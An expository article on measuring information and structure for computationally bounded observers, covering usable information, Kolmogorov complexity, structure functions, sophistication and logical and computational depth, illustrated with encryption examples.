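# Information and structure relative to computationally bounded observers

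## What changes when information is measured for an observer with limited computation?

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, measures in bits how uncertain a quantity is and how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its standard measures depend only on probabilities, not on how much computation it takes to get from the data to the answer. Here, an observer is any person or program that predicts, learns or tests, and a bounded observer must do so within a stated amount of computation. The standard measures can be badly wrong for a bounded observer, and encryption is the clearest example.

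*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. Suppose that every evening a headquarters sends a garrison one of two orders, "hold" or "attack", under public-key encryption. The garrison publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages and keeps private the key that decrypts them. Headquarters mixes 256 fresh random bits into each encryption, so the same order looks different every evening. An eavesdropper who has the public key and the ciphertext (the encrypted message) could, with unlimited time, encrypt both orders with each of the $2^{256}$ possible random strings and see which order produces the ciphertext. Only one can, because otherwise the garrison could not decrypt reliably. The ciphertext and the public key together therefore determine the order completely.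 But there are about $10^{77}$ strings to try, and if the scheme is secure, no feasible method does noticeably better than ignoring the ciphertext and guessing.

Some encryption withstands even an eavesdropper with unlimited computation. With a one-time pad, sender and receiver already share a random key as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the key bit is 1. Any ciphertext is then equally likely whatever the message, so the two share no information, as *Cryptographic Nature* (2015) sets out. Shannon proved that such perfect secrecy requires a shared secret at least as large as the total entropy of the messages it protects. The survey *Mathematical foundations of modern cryptography* adds that public-key encryption provably cannot meet this standard. Its security has to rest on the assumption that the adversary has limited computation. By Shannon's measure,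 a public-key ciphertext therefore contains all the information in the message and a one-time-pad ciphertext contains none of it, but a bounded eavesdropper learns nothing from either.

### The measures for an unlimited observer

Say that headquarters orders "hold" on nine evenings in ten and "attack" on the tenth, at random. An outcome $x$ with probability $P(x)$ has a surprisal of $\log_2 1/P(x)$ bits: 0.15 for "hold", 3.32 for "attack". The entropy is the average surprisal,

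$$H(X) = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)],$$

here about 0.47 bits an evening. It is also a lower bound on the average number of bits that anyone needs to transmit the orders, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) recall in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

The same logarithm scores predictions. A predictor that gave probability $Q(x)$ to the outcome that then occurred incurs a log loss of $\log_2 1/Q(x)$, and a coder that builds its code from $Q$ spends that many bits on the outcome, apart from rounding that becomes negligible over a long message. Log loss is therefore a codelength, and to predict well is to compress well. Someone who thinks the two orders equally likely spends 1 bit an evening where 0.47 would do. The waste, 0.53 bits, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the true distribution $P$ from the predictor's $Q$:

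$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{P}[\log_2 P(X)/Q(X)].$$

It is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$.

Mutual information is a drop in entropy, $I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$, where the last term is the entropy left in $Y$ once $X$ is known. Let $Y$ be the order and $X$ the ciphertext with its public key. Together, the ciphertext and key determine the order, so no entropy is left and the mutual information is the full 0.47 bits. For the one-time pad, it is zero. A bounded eavesdropper's expected log loss is 0.47 bits without the public-key ciphertext and about 0.47 bits with it. Xu and colleagues based V-information on this comparison, using only predictors from a fixed class.

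A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the mismatch sharper. For any function $t$,

$$I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y),$$

so computing on data cannot raise its mutual information with anything else. If $Y$ is a number from 0 to 3, all equally likely, and $X$ is a copy of it, then $X$ has 2 bits of information about $Y$. Whether $X$ is odd or even has 1 bit, and no later computation on that answer brings back the other. For a communication channel this is the right limit to know about. Now let $t$ be decryption. Xu and colleagues use RSA, a widely deployed public-key scheme, in its simple form without added random bits. An unlimited observer who knows the public key can compute plaintext from ciphertext and ciphertext from plaintext, so the two have identical mutual information with any label one might want to predict, such as the topic of the message. Yet a person or a text classifier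 can predict the label from the plaintext and gets nowhere with the ciphertext. The inequality holds here as everywhere. It bounds a quantity that decryption leaves unchanged, and that quantity is of no help in deciding whether to decrypt.

Entropy is a property of a distribution, so it cannot distinguish between two strings that were equally likely. A million tosses of a fair coin that all come up heads have the same surprisal as any irregular sequence of a million tosses. Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, applies to a single string. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ and halts, and changing the programming language shifts it by at most a constant that does not depend on $x$. A one-line program can output the million heads. Nearly all strings lack such a short program because there are too few short programs, and fewer than one string in a thousand has a program even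 ten bits shorter than itself. The definition puts no limit on how long the program may run, which matters for a bounded observer. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from random. A million bits of its output have very low Kolmogorov complexity, since the generator and its seed make up a short program.

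$K(x)$ is also a single number, in which regularity and accident are added together. A two-part code separates them. It gives first a model $H$ and then the data encoded with that model, and the minimum description length principle recommends the model with the smallest total,

$$L(x) = \min_{H}\,\{L(H) - \log_2 P(x \mid H)\},$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits that describe the model and the other term is the log loss of the data under it. Take a record of 1,000 evenings with exactly 100 attacks, in no pattern, and leave out the few bits that say what kind of model is in use:

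| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both orders equally likely | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| "Attack" with probability 0.1 | 10 | 469 | 479 |
| The whole record, copied into the model | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

Stating how many of the 1,000 orders were attacks takes 10 bits and saves 531. The middle model wins, and it reasonably splits the record into 10 bits of regularity and 469 bits of noise. But the formula does not limit how long the winning model takes to run or how long it would take to find.

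### What counts as efficient

Theorists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that on inputs of length $n$ it takes at most about $n^c$ steps for some fixed $c$. Exhaustive search over $n$ bits takes $2^n$ steps. At $n = 100$, a cubic algorithm needs a million steps, while exhaustive search needs about $10^{30}$, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

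Defining efficient computation as polynomial time is crude, but the definition has lasted because it is convenient. Ordinary computer designs can simulate one another with only a polynomial slowdown, so the class does not depend on the machine. An efficient procedure that calls another efficient procedure is still efficient. Cryptographers call an advantage over guessing negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$ as the key length $k$ grows. No polynomial number of repeated attempts can build a negligible advantage into a useful one.

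No one has proved that any of this encryption is hard to break. An eavesdropper can check a guess at the garrison's order and random string with one encryption. If every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve (P = NP), finding the right guess would be quick too, and any polynomial-time eavesdropper could break public-key encryption. Whether P = NP is still unknown (Cook, 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). On December 2, 2026, US agencies disclosed that AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", and said that these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency did not name the algorithms (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

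A result about growth rates can also make no difference to any computation that can be run in practice. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions with at most three variables each, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that solving it takes exponential time. *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted the conjecture with an algorithm, found by an internal Claude model, whose exponent grows more slowly than $n$. OpenAI also published a refutation. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's own parameters that the version of its algorithm that attains the main theorem's bound does not differ from exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. A month later, Anthropic published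 a quantum attack on the mathematics behind two encryption standards that is faster in theory than any previously known. Otto (2026) explains in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that the attack is far slower than earlier ones at the sizes in use.

Real limits on computation require finer distinctions than polynomial versus exponential. Finzi and colleagues count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. They also mention circuit depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence however many processors share the work. Depth matters for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because it applies a fixed number of layers to each token (a word or piece of a word) and can perform a longer sequence of computation only by writing out intermediate steps. Memory can be the limit instead. A difference in the computation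 two observers need can also matter without being exponential. In a scheme that Ralph Merkle published in 1978, the two honest parties do about $n$ steps of work and an eavesdropper needs about $n^2$, so if they do a million steps, the eavesdropper needs about a trillion.

### Running cost, search cost and samples

"Limited computation" can mean a limit on the computation needed to use a model the observer already has, or on the computation needed to find the model from data. Both are easily confused with a limit on data, which is the number of samples the observer sees.

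The exhaustive decrypter for the garrison's messages, from the opening example, is a short program that any student could write, so finding it takes almost no search, but no machine will ever finish running it. The decrypter that contains the private key runs in a fraction of a second, but an outsider cannot feasibly find it. A model of how often attacks occur is easy to both find and run, but is limited by the number of samples. Estimating a rate near one in ten with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 900 evenings, and a faster computer does not shorten the wait.

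A secret-key cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, isolates the gap between running a cipher and searching for its key. Finzi and colleagues describe how the numerical library JAX generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with a secret seed $s$ as the key, so the $k$-th output is $u_k = E(k, s)$. Suppose the key and each output block are 256 bits long, and an observer sees a million blocks.

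A complete model of this stream consists of the cipher's code, the key and a counter. It is a few thousand bits long and predicts all 256 million bits of the data without error, using one encryption per block. Two blocks are almost certainly enough to rule out every key but the right one, but searching for that key takes too long. A machine that tried $10^{18}$ keys a second would need more than $10^{51}$ years, and if the cipher is secure, there is no feasible shortcut. The remaining 999,998 blocks do not help. Without the key, the best the observer can do in practice is to treat the stream as coin tosses and use the full 256 million bits to describe it.

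A measure defined as a minimum over fast programs limits the program's running time but not the computation needed to find the program. For this one stream, its value is only a few thousand bits because a short, fast program containing the key can generate the stream, although nobody without the key could produce that program. The value is much larger if the measure is an average over streams with randomly drawn keys, because no single short program can contain every key. Two definitions of information for a bounded observer can therefore differ by a factor of many thousands for the same cipher.

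Machine learning also requires computation both to find a model and to run it, though in less extreme amounts. Finzi and colleagues use the approximations that training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations and running it takes about $2N$ per token. Training a network with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, 60 billion times the 2 billion needed to run it on one more token. Training is only one way to search for a network, so the first figure is not a lower bound on the operations needed to find it.

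These distinctions are relevant to whether different learners come to share concepts. A natural latent is a variable that can be inferred from each of several observations alone and that, once known, makes those observations independent of one another. The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which one reasoner's concepts must translate into another's. It assumes reasoners with unlimited computation, which leaves open whether those conditions still pick out concepts that learners with limited running time, search time and data can find.

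## How can structure be told apart from noise when computation is free?

The garrison example used a two-part code to split a record of 1,000 evenings into 10 bits of regularity and 469 bits of noise, but it compared only three models. In talks in 1973 and 1974, the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a way to compare every model that a program can describe, however long the program runs. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) reconstructs the proposal from a published abstract, a photograph of a blackboard and other people's accounts.

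### Kolmogorov's structure function

In this setting, a model of a string $x$ is any finite set $S$ of strings that contains $x$. Its complexity $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of $S$ and halts. Given the list, $\log_2 |S|$ bits are enough to state the position of $x$ in it, so the two-part code is $K(S) + \log_2 |S|$ bits long. A smaller set leaves fewer candidates for $x$ but usually takes more bits to describe.

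Suppose a coin lands heads two times in three, and 1,000 tosses give 667 heads. Stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits. About $2^{913}$ sequences have exactly 667 heads, so picking out the right one takes another 913 bits. The total of 923 bits is 77 fewer than the 1,000 needed to write out the tosses. For nearly all such sequences no program is much shorter, so almost all of the description is noise.

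The structure function of $x$ gives the log-size of the smallest model available for at most $\alpha$ bits:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}.$$

For the biased coin, a budget near zero allows only the set of all 1,000-bit strings, so the curve starts at a height of 1,000. At 10 bits it drops to 913. After that, each extra bit can at best halve the set that contains $x$, which lowers the curve by one. The curve then falls in a straight line and reaches zero at 923 bits, where the model contains only $x$.

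Every string's curve obeys similar limits, up to terms of order $\log n$ for a string of length $n$. It starts no higher than $n$ and falls by at least one bit for each extra bit of budget, because one bit is enough to specify which half of a set contains $x$. It can also drop suddenly when the budget becomes large enough for a much better model. It never goes below the sufficiency line, $K(x) - \alpha$, because the two-part code would then be shorter than the shortest program for $x$. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that every curve within these limits belongs to some string.

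A model on the sufficiency line is an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and the one with the shortest description is the minimal sufficient statistic. Shorter models miss some regularity in $x$, while longer ones encode noise. For the biased coin, the minimal sufficient statistic is the set of sequences with 667 heads.

Kolmogorov also proposed testing a model by whether $x$ is typical of the set, meaning that no short description singles it out from the other members. A bad model can pass this test. If $x$ and $y$ are unrelated random strings, $x$ is typical of the set $\{x, y\}$, but describing that set takes twice as many bits as describing $x$. Vereshchagin and Vitányi showed that minimising the size of the set avoids the problem. At every budget, $x$ is as typical of the smallest set containing it as the budget allows, again up to logarithmic terms.

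### Sophistication and effective complexity

In the 1980s Moshe Koppel gave the name "sophistication" to the length of the structural part of a nearly shortest description. Koppel worked with infinite sequences, and later authors simplified the definition for finite strings. In the version that Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) use in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, the model is a program $p$ that turns some input $d$ into $x$, and the sophistication of $x$ with slack $c$ is

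$$\mathrm{soph}_c(x) = \min\{|p| : p(d) = x \text{ for some } d,\ |p| + |d| \le K(x) + c\}.$$

The program $p$ must be total, meaning it halts on every input. Vitányi explains why in *Meaningful Information*. A universal interpreter is a fixed, short program that runs any program it receives as input. If it could serve as the model $p$, it would produce any string when given that string's shortest program as the input $d$. All the structure would then be in $d$, which counts as noise, and every string would have a sophistication of about zero. Requiring $p$ to be total rules out a universal interpreter, because some of the programs it receives never halt.

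The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd introduced effective complexity, which uses a probability distribution $P$ as the model. The sum of the description length $K(P)$ and the entropy $H(P)$ must be close to $K(x)$, and the surprisal of $x$ under $P$ must not greatly exceed $H(P)$. The effective complexity of $x$ is the smallest $K(P)$ among the distributions that meet these conditions. Antunes and colleagues collect the proofs that sophistication, the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic and effective complexity agree up to terms of order $\log n$ in both the score and the slack. For a million-bit string, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so the choice among them hardly matters when the score is large.

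All of them give low scores to both very regular and very random strings, as these million-bit examples show:

| String | A cheap sufficient model | Bits for the model | Bits of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | The string alone | A few dozen | 0 |
| Fair coin tosses | All million-bit strings | A few dozen | 1,000,000 |
| 500,000 coin tosses, then 500,000 zeros | All strings whose second half is zeros | A few dozen | 500,000 |
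| A cipher's output under a random 256-bit key | The outputs under every possible key | The length of the cipher's code | 256 |

The string of zeros takes very few bits to describe. The coin tosses take a million, but the set of all strings of the same length is very simple to describe and accounts for everything about them except chance. The cipher's output looks like coin tosses to anyone without the key, but when computation is free it counts as a short program with 256 bits of noise.

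### Strings that are nearly all structure

A counting argument produces a highly sophisticated string. There are fewer than $2^{10{,}001}$ programs of at most 10,000 bits that list a set of at most $2^{19{,}998}$ strings and then halt. Their sets together contain fewer than $2^{29{,}999}$ strings, so more than half of all 30,000-bit strings are in none of the sets. Let $x$ be the first such string in alphabetical order.

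Any model of $x$ that takes 10,000 bits or fewer to describe has more than $2^{19{,}998}$ members, so a two-part code using it takes more than 19,998 bits. But $x$ has a program only slightly longer than 10,000 bits. The program contains the number of set-listing programs described above, which takes at most 10,001 bits to write down. It runs all the candidates side by side until that many have finished, then prints the first 30,000-bit string missing from their sets. Every sufficient model of $x$ therefore takes more than 10,000 bits to describe, which is nearly the length of the shortest description of $x$. Vitányi proved that for every length $n$, some strings have a sophistication within about $\log n + 2\log\log n$ bits of $n$ itself.

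No one can write out such a string and prove that it is highly sophisticated, because of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. A program could search all the proofs in a formal system until it found one showing that a particular string has complexity greater than $L$, and then print that string. The program needs only the axioms, the number $L$ and a search routine. If $L$ is greater than the program's length, the program would print a string that had been proved to have no program that short. A sound system therefore contains no such proof. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives an example for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Almost all 6,000-bit strings have a complexity above 5,000, but ZFC cannot prove this for any one of them. A string's sophistication cannot be much greater than its complexity, so, as Finzi and colleagues point out, the same limit applies to proofs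 of high sophistication.

Vitányi cites a proof that no algorithm can estimate sophistication to within $n/(10 \log n)$ bits for every string $x$, even when given $K(x)$ along with $x$. For a million-bit string, that margin is about 5,000 bits.

### Sensitivity to the slack

A small change in the slack $c$ can greatly change a string's sophistication. Antunes and colleagues proved that, for infinitely many strings, raising the slack from $c$ to $c + e\log c$ lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. Here $e$ is a fixed constant, and the increase in slack does not grow with the string's length. For a million-bit string of this kind, the increase would remove at least 750,000 bits of supposed structure.

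The shape of the structure function explains how this can happen. The curve can come within a few bits of the sufficiency line at a very simple model, run parallel to the line for a long way, and meet it only at a very complex model. Raising the slack from just below that gap to just above it therefore lets the simple model qualify, when before only the complex one did.

One remedy is coarse sophistication, which adds the slack $c$ to the score and minimizes the sum $c + \mathrm{soph}_c(x)$ over all $c$. Antunes and colleagues note that weighting the slack slightly differently can also change the result drastically. This instability is a good reason to use the whole curve, as Kolmogorov did, rather than a single number, but the curve has a more serious problem with ordinary data.

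### Why ordinary data score low

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated cream mixing into coffee on a grid. A half-mixed cup, full of tendrils, looks more complex than separate layers or a uniform mixture, so they wanted a measure that would rise and then fall as the cream mixed. They found that sophistication stays low throughout, because the simulation is a short program that uses random bits. For any output, the set of all outputs with about the same probability can serve as the model. Describing this set takes only the short program and a few bits to state the probability, and the actual output is almost certainly typical of the set.

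The argument applies to any random source with a short description. The probability that a sample falls more than $c$ bits short of being typical is at most $2^{-c}$ (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016, *Algorithmic statistics*). When $c = 20$, this probability is less than one in a million.

Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, starts from the string and makes no assumption about its source. The halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops, and no algorithm can answer it for every program. The halting sequence $\mathcal{H}$ is the infinite list of correct answers, one bit per program. The information it has about $x$ is

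$$I(x;\mathcal{H}) = K(x) - K(x \mid \mathcal{H}),$$

the number of bits by which access to the answers would shorten the shortest program for $x$. For typical coin tosses the answers are no help. For the 30,000-bit string constructed above they save about 10,000 bits, because anyone who had them could work out how many of the set-listing programs halt.

Using a theorem by Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, Epstein shows that the structure function reaches the sufficiency line at a budget of about $I(x;\mathcal{H})$ bits, plus logarithmic terms. If $x$ has little information about the halting problem, the curve reaches the line almost at once, and the total length of the best two-part code, $\alpha + h_x(\alpha)$, is flat from there on. Epstein calls such structure functions flat.

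A universal interpreter with a time limit helps explain the result. Models must be total, which rules out an unlimited interpreter but allows one that gives up after $10^{10^{100}}$ steps, because it halts on every input. That limit takes very few bits to describe, and the running time doesn't matter when computation is free. If the slack covers the description of the interpreter and its limit, this one model is sufficient for every string whose shortest program finishes in time. An encyclopedia's shortest program would presumably contain much grammar and many facts about the world, but if it finishes in time, all of that counts as noise because it is part of the interpreter's input. Only strings whose short programs all run past the limit can need a different model, and logical depth measures that running time directly.

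Whether such strings occur in nature is a question about physics, and Epstein answers it using Leonid Levin's Independence Postulate. The postulate holds that if $n$ bits of mathematics define one sequence and $k$ bits of instructions locate another in the physical world, the two share fewer than $n + k + c$ bits of information, where $c$ is a small constant. A short statement defines the halting sequence, and a short address locates a file on a computer, so under the postulate the file has little information about the halting problem and its structure function is flat. Epstein concludes that the unrestricted theory is not about strings in the physical world.

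The postulate is unproved, but a theorem supports it. A program that uses random bits has only a small chance, falling as $2^{-m}$, of producing a string with $m$ more bits of information about the halting sequence than the program has. A highly sophisticated string is therefore very unlikely to come from physics that a short program can simulate, even if the program uses random bits. Vereshchagin and Shen are more cautious and call it a philosophical question whether such strings appear in the real world.

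If Epstein is right, almost nothing in nature counts as highly structured when computation is unlimited. A living cell, a novel and a million coin tosses would all have tiny sophistication compared with the length of their descriptions. This would also be a problem for proposals based on the shape of the structure function. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, treat several drops in this curve as the hallmark of emergence, in which a system has patterns at more than one level. In natural data, all of these drops would have to fit within the small range of model complexities before the curve reaches the sufficiency line.

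### Restricting the models

Epstein proposes restricting the models severely, as practical uses of the minimum description length principle already do. One might allow only Markov chains, in which the probability of the next bit depends on a fixed number of preceding bits. This class contains no universal interpreter, so not every regularity can count as noise. But Markov chains also miss simple patterns. For example, a very short program can write the binary numbers one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). In the long run, all blocks of a given length are equally frequent in the resulting sequence, so no Markov chain can compress it by any fixed percentage.

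Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, studies this trade-off for models based on symmetry. A group of transformations sorts strings into classes, where two strings share a class if some transformation in the group turns one into the other. Only such classes may serve as models. With invertible linear transformations, 79 of the 255 non-empty sets of three-bit strings qualify. Banerjee proves that some longer strings have a sophistication near zero but no sufficient linear-symmetry model that is much shorter to describe than the string's own shortest program. More generally, any collection of symmetry models small enough to search misses some simple structure. An unsuccessful search therefore shows that a string lacks structure of the chosen kind, but not that it is random.

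Another reply allows any finite set as a model but requires a closer connection between the string and its model. Some unusual strings have sufficient models that mostly encode how many strings have short programs, which is hardly a feature of the data. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) describes a stricter test based on total conditional complexity, $CT(S \mid x)$, the length of the shortest program that turns $x$ into $S$ and halts on every other input. A model is strong if this length is small. Banerjee explains that strong models are essentially the classes produced when a simple scheme sorts all strings of a given length, so a strong model must come from a rule that also applies to other data.

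This excludes the counting models but leaves some strings with no strong minimal sufficient statistic. It does not make ordinary data look more structured. Any model with a short description is strong, because a short program can ignore its input and print the model. The time-limited interpreter's set of outputs is strong for the same reason.

Aaronson and colleagues instead suggest limiting computation for both the program that generates the model and the one that picks out the string. The set of all equally likely coffee cups has a short description, but listing its members could take far too long, so their argument that sophistication stays low no longer applies. According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd had also suggested a time limit for the programs that compute their distributions. Finzi and colleagues include a limit on running time in the definition of epiplexity.

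## What does computation time say about a string's structure?

Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length but not on its running time. In the 1965 paper that introduced the measure, Kolmogorov called this an important deficiency, because some objects have very short programs that take unrealistically long to run. Semenov and colleagues point out that this remark already contains the definition of time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, $K^t(x)$, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ within $t$ steps. As $t$ increases, $K^t(x)$ never rises, and it eventually reaches $K(x)$.

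*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) describes $K^t(x)$ as the best compression of $x$ when decompression must finish within a time limit $t$. Finding that compression may take any amount of time, so cipher output has a low $K^t$ as soon as $t$ is long enough to run the cipher.

Kolmogorov promised further work on $K^t$ but never published any. Semenov and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The first is that step counts depend on the type of computer, and no one type is the right choice. The second is that many questions about $K^t$ depend on whether P = NP or on related open problems. For example, if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert) exist, a basic rule about the complexity of pairs of strings fails under time limits. $K^t$ is also hard to compute for typical strings exactly when one-way functions exist, by a theorem of Liu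 and Pass that *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) restates.

### Short programs that run too long

The gap between $K$ and $K^t$ can be almost as large as the string. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so they cannot output all $2^n$ strings of length $n$. For any computable time limit $t(n)$, even one as large as $2^{2^n}$ steps, let $x$ be the first $n$-bit string, in alphabetical order, that none of these programs outputs within $t(n)$ steps. Then $K^{t(n)}(x) \ge n$.

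Yet $x$ has a very short program. It runs every program shorter than $n$ bits for $t(n)$ steps, crosses out their outputs and prints the first $n$-bit string left. Apart from this fixed routine, the program needs only the number $n$, so $K(x)$ is of order $\log n$. For a million-bit string, that is about 20 bits plus the routine. There is no contradiction, because this program runs for longer than $t(n)$ steps.

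Semenov and colleagues also recount a more familiar example, from Adleman (1979), *Time, Space and Randomness*. The number $2^{136}+1$ has a short description and is easy to compute from it, while a random number of similar size has no short description. The largest prime factor of $2^{136}+1$ also has a short description, but computing its digits means factoring a 41-digit number. A laptop can now do this in under a second, and the factor is 373200722470799764577. But no published method is fast enough to factor typical thousand-digit numbers on ordinary computers.

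Adleman's memo also connects the time a program takes to run with the time it takes to find, in a theorem that *On a paper by Leonard Adleman* (Matos, 2013) restates using $K^t$. Suppose that for some fixed $k$, every number has a program of at most $k \log_2 n$ bits that turns it into its list of prime factors in $n^k$ steps, where $n$ is the length of the list in bits. The program may differ from number to number, and nobody needs to know in advance which one works. Factoring is then easy, because there are only about $n^k$ programs to try, and each answer can be checked by multiplying the factors together. With $n = 1{,}024$ and $k = 2$, there are about two million programs to run for a million steps each, which takes about 40 minutes at a billion steps a second. Finding a fast program therefore takes little computation if the program is only logarithmically long, but a program that has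 to contain a 256-bit key is far too long to find this way.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed in the 1970s that running time could measure how organized an object is. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he describes logical depth as the plausible number of computational steps in an object's causal history. If the shortest program for an object is its most plausible explanation, the program's running time is the length of the most plausible history. A fossil is deep because it is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution. Old rocks have isotope ratios that reveal their age, but a quick simulation could reproduce the whole aging process, so the rocks are shallow.

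Bennett first considered defining a string's depth as the running time of its shortest program, but rejected the idea because tiny changes could alter the result enormously. Suppose the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string has 1,000 bits and runs for $10^{30}$ steps, while a 1,003-bit program contains the string and prints it in about 1,000 steps. A slight change to the string, or a switch to another computer, could make the second program the shorter one, and the depth would then fall from $10^{30}$ to about 1,000.

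The remedy is to allow programs up to $s$ bits longer than the shortest and take the fastest:

$$\mathrm{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\mathrm{time}(p) : p \text{ outputs } x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\}.$$

The number $s$ is the significance level. In the example, the depth is $10^{30}$ for $s$ up to 2 and about 1,000 from $s = 3$ onwards. A computer that takes its program from coin tosses is only $2^3 = 8$ times as likely to receive the slow program as the fast one, so the string is weak evidence of a long history. If the fast program were 100 bits longer than the slow one, the odds would be $2^{100}$ to one. Bennett's own definition weights every program that outputs $x$ by the probability that coin tosses produce it. An object is "$t$ deep with $b$ bits confidence" if programs that halt within $t$ steps have less than a fraction $2^{-b}$ of the total weight.

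Coin tosses are shallow because no program is much shorter than the one that simply prints them, and that program is fast. A million zeros are shallow because a short loop produces them quickly. The cipher output is shallow too, since the program containing the key is short and fast. In the essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012), Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if it is hard to compute a near-shortest program for it from the object itself, which can be true even of a shallow string.

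Bennett argued that any measure of organization should obey a slow growth law, meaning that organization cannot appear quickly except by luck. A flask of sterile nutrient does not suddenly turn into a bacterial culture, although the second law of thermodynamics allows it. Adding one bacterium makes the change easy, but that bacterium already contains nearly all the organization of its descendants.

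Depth obeys this law. A short proof uses an equivalent view of significance, in which an object is deep if every fast program for it can be compressed by many bits. Suppose that $x$ is shallow, so it has a fast program $p$ that is nearly incompressible, and that a short, fast rule $q$ turns $x$ into $y$. Running $p$ and then $q$ produces $y$ quickly. If $y$ were deep, this combined program could be compressed by many bits. It can't be, because $p$ is nearly incompressible and $q$ is short, so $y$ is not deep.

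Two shallow objects can be deep together. If a deep message is encrypted with a one-time pad, the pad and the ciphertext each look like coin tosses and are almost certainly shallow. But anyone who has both can quickly recover the message, so by the slow growth law the pair must be deep.

Aaronson and colleagues object that short, fast programs can produce very complicated patterns. Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, does this, and simulating the tendrils of cream in a half-mixed cup of coffee need not take long either. This is a sound objection to using depth as a measure of how much structure an object has, but not to Bennett's interpretation of depth as evidence of how much computation produced the object.

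### Computational depth

A plot of $K^t(x)$ against $t$ shows the whole trade-off between program length and running time. Logical depth fixes how many extra bits a program may have and measures the time needed. Computational depth, which Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues introduced in *Computational Depth*, compares complexities instead. In its time-bounded form it fixes the time and measures the extra bits:

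$$D^t(x) = K^t(x) - K(x).$$

With the definitions above, $D^t(x) \le s$ exactly when $\mathrm{depth}_s(x) \le t$. For the million-bit string constructed earlier, $D^t$ is nearly a million bits even with a limit of $2^{2^n}$ steps. For coin tosses and cipher output, it is close to zero at any reasonable limit.

Computational depth is informative about search when it is measured relative to the problem, so that every program also receives the problem as input. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006) showed in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find* how to find a satisfying assignment for any logical formula that has one of logarithmic depth. A counting argument explains why this works. Suppose a fast program of $m$ bits can compute some satisfying assignment from the formula, but no much shorter program can, however slow. Then many satisfying assignments must have fast $m$-bit programs, because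 if only a few did, a much shorter, slow program could list them all and pick this one out by its position. Random $m$-bit programs therefore output a satisfying assignment often enough for a polynomial number of attempts to succeed.

A cipher's 256-bit key is deep relative to the cipher's output. Given the output, a very short program can find the key by exhaustive search. If no attack is much faster than exhaustive search, any program that finds the key quickly from the output must already contain nearly all 256 bits. The output has almost no computational depth on its own.

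A talk also titled *Computational Depth* applied the measure to average running times. An algorithm is polynomial-time on average for every "reasonable" distribution of inputs if and only if its running time on each input is at most exponential in that input's depth. Such an algorithm can therefore be very slow only on deep inputs.

### Depth and sophistication

Sophistication counts the bits of structure in a nearly shortest description, while logical depth counts steps, so comparing them requires converting time to length. The inverse of the Busy Beaver function does this. $BB(k)$ is the longest running time of any halting program of at most $k$ bits, and its inverse, $bb(t)$, is the length of the shortest program that halts after at least $t$ steps. The logical depth converted into bits is then $\mathrm{depth}^{bb}_c(x) = bb(\mathrm{depth}_c(x))$.

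Antunes and colleagues, in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, proved that there is a constant $e$ such that, for every $c$ and every sufficiently long string $x$ of length $n$,

$$\mathrm{depth}^{bb}_{c+e\log n}(x) \le \mathrm{soph}_c(x) + e\log n,$$

$$\mathrm{soph}_{c+e\log n}(x) \le \mathrm{depth}^{bb}_c(x) + e\log n.$$

Koppel, in *Complexity, Depth, and Sophistication*, had proved a similar equivalence for infinite strings in 1987.

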